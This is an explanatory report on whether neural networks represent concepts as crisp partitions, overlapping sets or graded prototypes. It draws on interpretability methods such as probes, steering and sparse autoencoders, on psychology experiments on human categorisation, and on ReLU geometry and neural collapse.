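# Crisp partitions, overlapping sets or graded prototypes: how neural networks represent concepts

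## Concepts, activations and three ways to model a category

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Engineers don't set these numbers themselves, but write a training procedure that corrects them a little at a time until the network does well on its examples. They can therefore know exactly how a network learned without knowing what it learned. Interpretability researchers try to find out what it learned by examining the values it computes between its input and its output. Much of their work is a search for concepts, which are signs in these values that the network has detected something, such as a bird in a photograph or a lie in a conversation.

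Even if the search succeeds, researchers still have to work out what kind of category they have found. The network might sort everything into exclusive kinds, so that an animal counts as a bird or a bat but never both. It might keep many separate yes-or-no categories that overlap freely. It might have something closer to a best example of a bird, with membership fading as cases become less like it. Some researchers defend a fourth answer, in which concepts lie along continuous curved surfaces and have no natural borders. The answer matters for learned values, which are standards, such as honesty or avoiding harm, that training has made a network act on. An engineer who wants to change such a standard, or check that it is in place, needs to know whether to look for a border between kinds, a yes-or-no category or a best example.

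### What researchers measure

Neural networks compute in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is the list that a layer computes for one input. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate activation for each token at each layer. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in *d*-dimensional space, and the space of all possible activations at a layer is called its activation space. In a large language model, *d* is in the thousands, but the same geometry applies in two dimensions, which can be drawn on paper.

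In this report, a concept is a category, whether or not people have a word for it, and its extension is the set of things it applies to. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts, and it also allows for concepts with no natural human description.

Four geometric terms recur. The centroid of a group of activations is their average. A direction is a line through activation space, and position along it is taken as the strength of a property. If the vector $w$ points along the line, the strength in an activation $h$ is $w \cdot h$, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in $w$ and $h$ and adding the results. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as a disc does but a crescent does not. A manifold is a curved,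 low-dimensional surface within the space, such as a ring on which the days of the week might sit in order.

Researchers test whether activations carry a property by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. For example, they label activations from true and false sentences and fit a rule that separates the two groups. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ and classifies the property as present when the result is above zero. Researchers test whether a direction affects the output by steering, which means changing activations while the network runs. The usual formula is $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. A popular choice for $v$ is the difference between two centroids. For refusal, Barez and colleagues describe averaging activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the average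 over prompts that it answers.

Probes and steering both require the researcher to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network trained to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary has to be large because networks seem to store more properties than they have dimensions, on directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. An SAE has two halves. The encoder decides how active each dictionary entry is:

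$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

In words: compare the activation $h$ with a learned pattern $e_i$, add an offset $b_i$, and replace any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active entries:

$$\hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $d_i$ is entry $i$'s direction in activation space, which *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) and other works call its decoder direction. Training penalises both the error between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ and the total activity of the entries. The second penalty keeps most entries at zero on any given input. An SAE feature is one dictionary entry together with the inputs on which it is active.

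In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. The largest had about 34 million entries. In all three, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token on average, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the dictionary had been trained only on text.

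An SAE feature is zero on most inputs and positive on the rest, so it gives both a yes-or-no category (active or inactive) and a degree. We can't tell from the formulas whether the network itself uses the category, the degree or neither.

### The three pictures as functions

Each picture of a category is a kind of function on activation space. Write $\mathbb{R}^d$ for that space.

A **crisp partition** is a single function $c: \mathbb{R}^d \to \{1, \dots, K\}$ that assigns each point exactly one of $K$ labels. The regions defined by these labels, called cells, cover the whole space without overlapping.

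**Overlapping sets** are a family of indicator functions, one per concept. Each function $s_k: \mathbb{R}^d \to \{0, 1\}$ assigns 1 to points in the set and 0 to points outside it. The functions do not constrain one another, so a point may belong to several sets or to none.

**Graded prototypes** are also a family of functions, $m_k: \mathbb{R}^d \to [0, 1]$, but their values can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The idea of graded membership goes back to *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965), which described classes with a continuum of grades between zero and one. The prototype picture adds that each concept has a central point $p_k$ and that membership falls with distance from it. In a closely related picture, the network compares new cases with many stored instances, called exemplars, and keeps no summary point.

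Membership in a category is easily confused with typicality, which is how good an example of the category something is. A penguin is an atypical bird but still fully a bird. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces framework treats categories as regions of a geometric space. In one version, a sharp boundary determines membership and the region's centroid serves as the prototype. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) treats closeness to that centroid as typicality. Finding that some birds lie nearer the centroid than others therefore doesn't refute a sharp boundary around birds, because the graded model requires membership itself to come in degrees.

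### One tomato, three answers

In a space with two coordinates, sweetness and savoury use, each scored from 0 to 10, the fruit prototype might be at (8, 2), the vegetable prototype at (2, 8) and a tomato at (4, 6).

The partition gives each item the label of its nearest prototype. The tomato lies $\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} \approx 5.7$ from the fruit prototype and $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$ from the vegetable prototype, so the partition labels it *vegetable* and records nothing else about it.

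With overlapping sets, we can count anything with sweetness of at least 3 as a fruit and anything with savoury use of at least 5 as a vegetable. The tomato passes both tests, so it is both a fruit and a vegetable.

We can model graded membership as $m = \exp(-\text{distance}/4)$, which equals 1 at the prototype and shrinks towards 0 far away. This gives the tomato a grade of about 0.24 as a fruit and 0.49 as a vegetable. These grades are not probabilities, and they do not have to add up to 1. A grade of 0.49 describes the extent to which the tomato is a vegetable, rather than uncertainty about whether it is one.

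The three models also treat plain water, at (0, 1), differently. In the overlapping-set model, it fails both membership rules and belongs to neither set. In the graded model, its memberships are low, at 0.13 and 0.16. The partition has to give it a label, and labels it a vegetable because it lies slightly closer to the vegetable prototype. A designer could add a third cell for "other", but would have to decide where its boundaries go.

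### Turning one picture into another

The nearest-prototype rule already turns prototypes into a partition. Each cell of the partition, called a Voronoi cell, contains the points closer to one prototype than to any other. In the food example, the border is the diagonal where sweetness equals savoury use. *The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024) describes Gärdenfors's two routes to this result. One starts with convex regions and takes the central object of each as its prototype, while the other starts with prototypes and derives the regions.

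With ordinary straight-line distance the cells are always convex, and the algebra behind this matters later. The condition "at least as close to $p_1$ as to $p_2$" is $\|h - p_1\|^2 \le \|h - p_2\|^2$. The $\|h\|^2$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$2(p_2 - p_1) \cdot h \le \|p_2\|^2 - \|p_1\|^2.$$

That is the kind of linear test a linear probe performs. A successful linear probe is therefore compatible with a network that compares distances to two prototypes and with one that has only a border and no prototypes. Even if there are prototypes, their positions can't be worked out from the border alone. Prototypes at (6, 4) and (4, 6) would produce the same diagonal, but the tomato would then match the vegetable prototype exactly.

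A threshold turns graded membership into a set. This set is called an alpha-cut, and it contains every point whose membership is at least the threshold (Weisstein, *Fuzzy Set*). The result depends heavily on the threshold chosen. At 0.2 the tomato is both a fruit and a vegetable, at 0.4 it is only a vegetable, and at 0.5 it is neither.

Intersecting sets, in turn, produce cells. The two food rules divide the plane into four: fruit only, vegetable only, both, and neither. Every point lies in exactly one cell, so the cells form a partition. A defender of partitions could always describe a network's overlapping sets this way, but $n$ rules can yield up to $2^n$ cells, so the number of cells can double with each new concept.

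A partition is also a special case of a family of sets, in which every point belongs to exactly one set. A set is in turn a special case of a graded membership function, one that takes only the values 0 and 1. If "graded" meant only "some function with values from 0 to 1", it would fit any finding and so could not explain it. The prototype picture can be wrong only because it adds the claims that a category has a centre and that membership declines with distance from it. Experiments have to test these claims.

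Gärdenfors proposed that a natural category is a convex region of a conceptual space, which *Concept Formation* states as Criterion P. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) found approximate convexity throughout trained models of images, audio, text, human activity and medical scans. This is evidence that concepts occupy orderly regions, but it does not distinguish between the three pictures, because each can produce convex regions. Voronoi cells are convex, as are sets with a single linear threshold and the disc left by thresholding a membership that falls evenly with distance.

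### Stored code, read-out and behaviour

All three rules started with the tomato at (4, 6) and differed only in how they treated that point. Knowing where a network places tomatoes therefore does not, on its own, show which model is right. To answer "How does the network represent fruit?", we first have to specify the level: the stored code (the arrangement of activations at a layer), the read-out (what later layers take from that arrangement) or behaviour (what the network finally does).

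The division follows a distinction that several fields have reached separately. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compared how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. They separate states that merely carry information, states that carry useful information in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. Their example of the gap between the first two is the retina, whose output contains an object's identity in a form that needs much more processing before anything can act on it. The stored code covers the first two levels. The third splits into read-out and behaviour, since Baker and colleagues count an effect on another part of the system as use even when the system's behaviour doesn't change.

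In real networks, the information that probes can read from activations can differ from the information the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, on a counting task. At the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the patches that showed objects, yet replacing the activations of those patches no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing activations flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

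Each level therefore calls for its own kind of experiment. Probes and measurements of shape address the stored code, with a precaution that Barez and colleagues recommend: train the same probe on random labels too, and credit the network only with the accuracy above that baseline. The read-out takes an intervention. One method, amnesic probing, deletes whatever lies along a probe's direction $w$,

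$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

and checks what changes downstream. A change is evidence that the network was using the information. No change is weaker evidence that it was not, because another copy may survive elsewhere.

Besides showing that a direction matters, steering can help distinguish the pictures, because they predict different responses to a gradual push. Suppose the tomato moves along the line from the vegetable prototype to the fruit prototype. Under the partition, its label stays "vegetable" until (5, 5) and flips to "fruit" just past it. Under the two set rules, the tomato is a fruit the whole way and stops being a vegetable just past the same point. Graded membership in fruit rises smoothly from 0.24 to 0.35 at (5, 5) and reaches 1 at the prototype, (8, 2). If the push continues to (10, 0), roughly where sugar would go, the partition and the set rule still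 give "fruit", and a property read along a direction would be stronger than at any earlier point, but prototype membership falls to 0.49. This peak and decline is the prototype picture's most distinctive prediction, and an experimenter who stops pushing at the centroid will miss it.

The table extends this to all three levels.

| Level | Favours a crisp partition | Favours overlapping sets | Favours graded prototypes |
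|---|---|---|---|
| Stored code | Activations form separate clumps with little between them, and each item sits in one clump | Properties occur in any combination, and an item with two properties carries both components | Activations thin out around a centre, and distance from it matches an independent measure of degree of membership |
| Read-out | Later layers respond alike to all points in a cell and switch abruptly at its border; one label displaces another | Each concept has its own threshold, and switching one on leaves the others alone | The response weakens steadily with distance from the centre on every side, including beyond it |
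| Behaviour | One answer per item, and the same one however the question is put | "Yes" to both fruit and vegetable, or "no" to both, with consequences drawn from each | Intermediate treatment of intermediate cases, even when the facts about the item are certain |

The bottom row is the easiest to observe but also to misread. An image classifier that must choose one label out of a thousand will behave like a partition whatever its middle layers contain, because it can't output two labels. Asking the same network a series of separate yes-or-no questions makes it look more like a family of sets. Low-confidence answers might come from graded membership, or from uncertainty about which side of a sharp line an item falls on. Behaviour is evidence for one of the three pictures only if the task also allowed behaviour that would fit the other two.

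Different models of a category can also be right at different levels of one network. One layer might store foods as a smooth cloud of activations, a later layer might apply two thresholds to that cloud, and the output might be a single word. Someone who studied only the cloud would report prototypes, someone who studied only the thresholds would report sets, and someone who read only the word would report a partition.

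## What experiments on human categories found

Since the 1970s, psychologists have debated whether human concepts are crisp partitions, overlapping sets or graded prototypes. They could not observe stored representations directly, so they relied on ratings, reaction times and yes-or-no answers. They found strong evidence against the idea that most everyday categories have definitions, but many of the same graded results also appear for categories that nobody thinks are graded. Graded measurements from a neural network can likewise lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that its categories are graded.

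### Definitions and family resemblance

On the classical view, a concept is defined by a set of conditions that are each necessary (every member meets them) and together sufficient (anything that meets them all is a member). For example, a grandmother is a female parent of a parent, whether or not she has white hair and a rocking chair. All members have equal standing. A classical concept is therefore an indicator function, and several such concepts form overlapping sets unless their definitions exclude one another.

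In 1973 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch reported two kinds of experiment that others later copied. In one, people rated how good an example of its category each item was. In the other, they judged whether statements that an item belonged to a category were true, and they answered faster when the item was a good example. *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975) then reported ratings for ten categories of common objects. For furniture, American students ranked chair and sofa at the top, lamp 31st and telephone 60th, whereas the classical view predicts no such ranking.

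Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for its source. They took up a suggestion by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that the things we call by one name may resemble each other as relatives do, through many overlapping similarities and no single shared trait. They chose 20 items from each of six categories, from chair to telephone for furniture, and had 400 students list attributes. Each student saw six items and had a minute and a half for each. An item's family resemblance score was

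$$F_i = \sum_{a \in A_i} n_a$$

where $A_i$ is the set of attributes credited to item $i$ and $n_a$ is the number of items in the category that have attribute $a$. An item scores highly if its attributes are common in its category.

Two of the six categories had no attribute that all 20 items shared, and the other four had only one each. For fruit it was "you eat it", which is also true of many other things. The scores nevertheless matched people's typicality ratings closely, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had 2. Rosch and Mervis thought people might feel sure that a category has a definition, even when they can't produce one, because they think of its best examples, which have a lot in common.

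These correlations don't establish causation, so Rosch and Mervis also invented categories of letter strings and controlled how many letters the members shared. In one set, students made an average of 2.8 errors on the strings with the most family resemblance and 5.5 on those with the least. After practice, they still recognised the strings with the most family resemblance faster, in 560 milliseconds against 692. A control set, in which every string had the same family resemblance, showed no such differences.

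Similarity ratings fit the prototype view too. When people rated the similarity of every pair of items in a category and a scaling program turned the ratings into distances, items with more family resemblance lay nearer the centre (correlations of 0.89 to 0.95). A category's neighbours also affect which of its members seem typical. Pictures of cars got lower typicality ratings the more attributes they shared with trucks, buses and motorcycles (a correlation of −0.86). The control strings, which had been equally easy, began to differ once students had to tell them apart from a category that used some of the same letters.

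### A centre or a store of instances

A high family resemblance score doesn't show that people store a centre. Counting how many members have each of an item's attributes gives the same total as comparing the item with every member in turn, itself included, and adding up the attributes they share:

$$F_i = \sum_j |A_i \cap A_j|$$

Someone who remembered individual chairs and never averaged them could produce the same ratings.

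Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed an exemplar theory of this kind, the context model, in 1978. Robert Nosofsky extended it in the 1980s into the generalized context model, in which the probability of putting item $x$ in category $A$ is

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s(x,a)}{\sum_{k} s(x,k)}, \qquad s(x,y) = e^{-c\,d(x,y)}$$

The numerator adds up the item's similarity to every stored member of $A$, and the denominator adds up its similarity to every stored member of every category. Similarity $s$ shrinks as distance $d$ grows, and $c$ sets how fast. The full model also weights each dimension by how much the person attends to it.

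An exemplar model and a prototype rule can classify the tomato at (4, 6) differently. Suppose someone has stored three fruits, mango (10, 0), apple (9, 1) and plantain (5, 5), and three vegetables, spinach (1, 8), cabbage (2, 8) and carrot (3, 8). Their averages are the same prototypes as before, (8, 2) and (2, 8), so the nearest-prototype rule still classifies the tomato as a vegetable. With $c = 1$, however, the exemplar model gives "fruit" a probability of 56%, because the tomato is close to the plantain. With $c = 0.25$, distant members count for more and the probability falls to 40%. An exemplar model can therefore behave like a prototype model if its similarity fades slowly enough with distance.

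Medin and Schaffer found a case where prototype and exemplar theories make opposite predictions. They taught people two categories of items that varied in four two-valued features. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The prototype of A is 1111. The item 1110 matches it on three features and 1010 matches it on only two of those three, so no weighting of the features can make 1010 the better match. An exemplar model predicts that 1010 will be easier because two stored items differ from it by one feature and both are in A, whereas 1110 has one such neighbour in A and two in B. People made fewer errors on 1010.

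A set of nine items with four features each is small, and its categories are poorly separated, which might encourage people to memorise the items. In 1998 J. David Smith and John Paul Minda fitted exemplar and prototype models at successive stages of learning. For small, poorly separated categories, the exemplar model fitted better even early on. For larger, better separated ones, the prototype model fitted much better at first but slowly lost that advantage. This is the best-known evidence that people move from prototype-like to exemplar-like behaviour as they learn, but that order may not be general. In 1981 Donald Homa and colleagues had concluded that exemplars matter most when people have little experience and that prototypes matter more later.

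The model's output is a probability of choosing an answer, not a degree of membership. The model divides each category's similarity by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1, which removes information about how similar the item is to the stored examples overall. With $c = 1$, plain water at (0, 1) therefore comes out as a vegetable 53% of the time, although it resembles none of the stored examples.

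### Disagreement about membership

Typicality ratings leave it unclear whether an item belongs to a category. On the scale that Rosch and Mervis used for pictures, a 7 meant the item fitted the category very poorly or wasn't a member at all, so a bad chair and a non-chair could get the same score. Chater, Lyon and Myers raised a similar objection to early experiments by the psychologist James Hampton, which used one scale for both typicality and membership. They argued that typicality and membership need independent measures, since a person who has just judged typicality may then judge membership by similarity.

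McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, measured category membership and typicality separately. Thirty Princeton students judged, yes or no, whether an item belonged to a category for 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, and judged them again weeks later. Another 24 rated typicality. Everyone agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers the second time. For items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets with no clear boundary.

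Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, plotted category membership against typicality for 482 of these items. The share of people who accepted an item as a member stayed near zero for the least typical items, rose steeply in the middle and levelled off near one. The overall correlation was 0.89. Obvious members and non-members inflate that figure, but predictions from typicality alone still correlated at 0.85 with the actual answers for the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people accepted.

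People accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than their typicality predicted, and tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. A follow-up with 20 students suggested that this was because people gave technical knowledge more weight when they decided membership in biological categories than when they rated typicality. For man-made objects, they paid more attention to rival categories when deciding membership. For example, a sewing machine may seem less acceptable as furniture once people consider that it could be an appliance.

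The students may also have disagreed because nobody told them why they were classifying anything. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, gave some students a technical purpose, such as tax rules for furniture, and others a practical one, such as a department store's stock database. A third group got no purpose. Neither purpose generally made people agree more or change their minds less. This counts against the idea that each person has several sharp concepts and just needs to be told which one to use, although a richer context than a stated purpose might still make their answers more consistent.

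Even so, we can't infer degrees of membership directly from the percentages. If 60% of people call chess a sport, everyone might be unsure, or 60% might be sure that it is and 40% sure that it isn't. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, argued from the retest data that both happen. People did change their answers, but their answers differed more from other people's than from their own earlier ones.

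### The problem of odd numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated Rosch's 1973 experiments with sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable, and added four categories that have definitions as a control: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. People rated some members of every category as better examples than others. In both kinds of category, they were also quicker to verify that the better examples belonged. In a third experiment, new participants first judged whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They said that membership in the defined categories was all or nothing, but still rated some members as better examples than others.

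Adults say that 400 is a better even number than 798, though both are equally even. Psychologists had treated the same pattern of answers as evidence that fruit has a graded structure. Armstrong and colleagues showed that these methods can't distinguish a graded category from a sharp one, because people give graded answers for both.

A test that comes out positive for every category can't show whether fruit has a sharp boundary, as oddness does, and the other evidence that fruit has blurred edges still stands. McCloskey and Glucksberg had asked about membership itself, and their participants changed their minds. To dismiss that result in the same way, someone would have to show that educated adults also change their minds about whether 798 is even. There is some sign of a similar effect in geometry, where adults are more likely to accept an equilateral triangle as a triangle than a scalene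 one. Those who reject the scalene triangle are making a mistake by their own definition. So people can give unstable yes-or-no answers because they misapply a sharp rule, as well as because the rule has no sharp edge.

Armstrong and colleagues outlined a dual theory to explain their results, in which a concept has a core that determines what belongs to it and an identification procedure that people use to recognise members quickly. For grandmother, the core is the family relation, and people might use grey hair to identify one. Ratings and reaction times would then measure the identification procedure. They did not think this solved everything, and argued that lists of features are too limited to describe mental categories in general.

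In 1997 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith drew a stronger conclusion from atypical but full members such as the penguin: typicality and membership must come from different psychological processes. Hampton replied that the inference fails, because two measures can behave differently and still depend on one underlying quantity. In his threshold model that quantity is similarity, $S$. Typicality rises with similarity all the way, while membership $M$ rises only inside a borderline region between $S_L$ and $S_H$:

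$$M = \begin{cases} 0 & S \le S_L \\ 2\left(\frac{S-S_L}{S_H-S_L}\right)^2 & S_L < S \le S_T \\ 1-2\left(\frac{S_H-S}{S_H-S_L}\right)^2 & S_T < S < S_H \\ 1 & S \ge S_H \end{cases}$$

Here $S_T$ is the midpoint, where membership is 0.5. Robins and penguins both lie above $S_H$, so both get full membership.

This version of prototype theory is more plausible than one in which membership starts to fall as soon as an item leaves the centre. It is also harder to test, because its membership function is flat near the centre, as a set's would be, so the prototype and set accounts differ only in the borderline region. Hampton accepts that the model does not cover concepts such as prime number, whose definitions people can state. The dispute is over how many everyday concepts are like these.

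Some experiments suggest that people rely less on hidden definitions than one might expect from the dual theory. In earlier work, Hampton told participants about a fruit that had grown on an orange tree but looked and tasted like a lemon because of special growing conditions. Only a third judged that it was really an orange. Likewise, only a third accepted that the offspring of two zebras was still a zebra after a special diet had made it look and behave like a horse.

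### Fuzzy logic and convex regions

Zadeh's fuzzy set theory gives rules for reasoning with degrees of membership. The grade of "not A" is one minus the grade of A, the grade of "A and B" is the lower of the two grades, and the grade of "A or B" is the higher. If a tomato is a vegetable to degree 0.49, then "it is a vegetable and it isn't" also has a grade of 0.49, though most people would call that statement false. Osherson and Smith criticized these rules in the early 1980s, partly with the "pet fish" problem. A guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or a fish, but under the rule for "and", its grade as a pet fish can't be higher than its grade as a pet or as a fish.

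Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee proposed a way to keep degrees of membership and avoid the contradiction. They considered every permissible way of drawing a sharp line around a category, and defined an item's degree as the share of those lines that include it. If the line for "tall" could fall anywhere from 170 to 180 centimetres, a man of 172 is tall to degree 0.2. But "he is tall and not tall" is false wherever the line falls, so its degree is zero. On this account, graded membership is an average over crisp categories. Hampton objected that the method works for height only because height puts people in order. For fruit, something else must explain why tomatoes belong to a higher degree than pumpkins, and he saw no candidate except similarity.

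Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces give this kind of similarity a geometry. Their dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness and saturation, and things that are farther apart are less similar. Gärdenfors claims that natural concepts are convex regions, meaning that anything between two members of a concept is also a member. This would explain how people can learn a word from so few examples. A child who has heard two shades called red can apply the word to every shade between them. The claim covers only natural concepts. People can also use concepts such as "not red", whose region isn't convex.

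A flat boundary can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. If people were built to learn convex categories, they should therefore find it harder to learn categories that no flat boundary can separate. Hampton cites a 1981 experiment by Medin and Paula Schwanenflugel in which people found certain categories of this sort no harder to learn. He also knew of no demonstration that natural categories commonly lack a flat boundary between them. The concepts people have may therefore still be convex, but the evidence gives less support to the idea that people can't easily learn other kinds.

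Lance Rips and Allan Collins tested how people judge a category that has hardly any members near its centroid. They showed participants the distribution of heights in a group such as ten-year-olds and their fathers. Participants rated a person of average height as more typical of the group, but thought that someone of a common child's or father's height was more likely to belong to it.

### Three quantities

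Typicality, degree of membership and confidence (how sure someone is that an item belongs) can each be a number that is higher for robins than for penguins, but the three need not vary together.

Typicality can change while membership stays fixed. In Hampton's example, the notes near the top of a piano are all clearly high, but each is a better example of a high note than the one below it. The best example of such a category is an extreme, so its typicality would be graded but would lack the peak and decline that mark a prototype. Lawrence Barsalou found that ideals of this kind affect typicality even in ordinary categories, so that a more effective weapon is a more typical one.

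People can be unsure whether something belongs to a category even when membership is all or nothing. Few people could say offhand whether 349,231 is prime, but nobody thinks it might be prime to some extent. People can also hesitate when they have all the relevant facts, as when someone knows a man's height to the millimetre but still hesitates to call him tall.

Experimenters can mix up the quantities by accident. Rips asked people to imagine a round object with a diameter halfway between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Over a range of such cases, 69% judged the object more similar to the category that varies little in size, like quarters, but 63% classified it in the more variable category, like pizzas. Rips took this as evidence that similarity doesn't determine membership. Hampton answered that the quarter category may require a higher level of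 similarity than the pizza category. He also pointed out that participants knew almost nothing else about the object, so they were estimating what it probably was, which is a measure of confidence.

### Tests for any system that categorises

Researchers can put the same tests to a person, an image classifier or a language model.

1. Repeat the measurement on odd numbers or another category with an exact definition. If the grades appear there too, they aren't evidence of graded membership.
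2. Ask about membership separately from typicality, and ask more than once. A program may repeat its answer word for word, so the experimenter should vary the phrasing or the context. Vague membership predicts that the changes of mind will cluster among borderline items.
3. Look for pairs in which the more typical item is the less accepted one, as happened with whales and fish. Several reliable pairs would count against a single scale of similarity.
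4. Supply all the relevant facts. Intermediate answers that then disappear were due to uncertainty.
5. Keep each category's average where it is and move the individual members, as in the plantain example. A system that stores only prototypes will give the same answers as before, and one that stores exemplars may not.
6. Try items beyond the centre of the category. Typicality that keeps rising there points to an ideal rather than a central prototype.
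7. Try items midway between two known members. If the system accepts both members and rejects what lies between them, the category isn't convex in the space that the experimenter has chosen.

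## The case for crisp partitions

Psychologists found little evidence that sharp definitions underlie most everyday concepts. The case for sharp borders is initially stronger in neural networks, because the arithmetic of many networks divides their inputs into cells that don't overlap. Researchers disagree about whether those cells, or larger regions made from them, correspond to concepts.

### Cells that follow from the arithmetic

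Many networks use ReLUs (rectified linear units), which follow the same formula as the SAE encoder. Each unit outputs a positive number on one side of a flat border in its input space and zero on the other.

Suppose a tiny network scores foods by adding the outputs of two such units, $\max(0, s-3)$ for sweetness $s$ and $\max(0, v-5)$ for savoury use $v$. Where both units are on, the network computes $s + v - 8$, so the tomato at (4, 6) scores 2. Where only the first is on it computes $s - 3$, where only the second is on it computes $v - 5$, and where neither is on it outputs 0. The units therefore divide the plane into four cells, each with one linear formula.

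For a layer of any size, the calculation is

$$y = W_2\, D\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $D$ is a grid of zeros with a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on. As long as no unit switches, $D$ stays the same and the whole expression is a linear map plus a constant. Deep ReLU networks, as *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) explains, divide a bounded input space in the same way into non-overlapping convex polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes like polygons but with any number of dimensions.

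This is a crisp partition, but an untrained network with random weights has one too. The cells are also far too small to be concepts. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counted on/off patterns in a two-layer transformer over 220,738 samples and found 67,313 in the first layer and 145,834 in the second, so each second-layer pattern covered about 1.5 samples on average. The theoretical maximum is much higher because it grows exponentially with depth. But Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that the average number in an untrained network is at most the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension, regardless of depth. Their experiments suggested that training doesn't change the number much.

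The output also doesn't jump at the border between two cells. Where sweetness is exactly 3, the first unit outputs zero under both cells' formulas, so the formulas agree there and only their slopes differ. If later layers received only the cell's label, the output would change abruptly at the border.

### The polytope lens

In 2022 a group of interpretability researchers proposed the polytope lens, which treats clusters of neighbouring polytopes as the basic units of meaning. Two polytopes that share a border differ in the state of only one unit, so they usually transform activations in similar ways. A network could therefore handle two inputs alike by mapping them to nearby polytopes. The researchers recorded each polytope as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per unit, and tested their idea on the image classifier InceptionV1 and on versions of the language model GPT-2.

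The researchers expected small regions to have a single meaning even where individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. When they clustered activations, most clusters did have one evident meaning, such as a type of animal or DNA sequences. Clustering the strings of ones and zeros also worked. But most of the directions they found in the same models had a single meaning too, so these results don't favour regions over directions.

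Their better evidence concerned the borders between polytopes. For pairs of images, they measured border density by counting the units that changed state between the two images' activations and dividing by the distance between those activations. Borders were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small, but it became more robust in later layers, where activations have more to do with an image's class. Polytope borders therefore seem to have some connection with meaning.

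They also expected that, as they scaled an activation up or down, the network's answer would change where borders were dense. They found a dense shell of borders when scaling down, but scaling up often changed the answer in areas with few borders. Transformers pose a further problem because they rescale each activation to a roughly standard length before a layer processes it, by a factor that depends on everything else stored in the activation. This rescaling would preserve a meaning tied to a direction but might not preserve one tied to a single bounded polytope.

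### One cell per token

A language model's final step produces a much coarser partition. For each token $j$, the model has a vector $W_j$ and an offset $b_j$ (often zero), and it scores the token as $W_j \cdot h + b_j$. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, showed that the token with the highest score is the one with the smallest value of

$$\left\|h - \tfrac{1}{2}W_j\right\|^2 - \left(b_j + \tfrac{1}{4}\|W_j\|^2\right).$$

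Expanding the square gives $\|h\|^2$ minus the token's score, and $\|h\|^2$ is the same for every token. The tokens therefore divide the final layer's space much as prototypes do in a Voronoi diagram, except that each centre has a weight that enlarges or shrinks its cell. Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one of these cells and a category as a union of cells, so the cell for "cat" can belong to both "pet" and "mammal".

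The theorem is exact, but it holds for any values of $W$ and $b$, so it isn't evidence that training produced a partition. The model also uses more than which cell an activation falls in. It converts the scores into a probability for every token and often picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. Two activations in the "cat" cell can give "dog" very different probabilities.

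### Neural collapse

Better evidence for a partition would be that training moves activations away from the borders and gathers them into separate clumps. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found this in image classifiers. They trained 480 networks, using three designs and seven datasets, and kept going long after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on their training images. In the last layer before the classification, four things happened together:

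- Activations from the same class shrank towards their centroid.
- The centroids became equally far from the overall average and equally far from one another.
- The classifier's weight vectors lined up with the centroids.
- The classifier's decisions came to match a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest centroid.

With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centroids, measured from the overall average, approaches $-1/(C-1)$. The limiting angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.

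A fully collapsed network has a crisp partition in its activations as well as its read-out. It gives every bird the same activation, so no bird is more typical than another. Its classes are also equally far apart, so cars are no more similar to trucks than to dogs.

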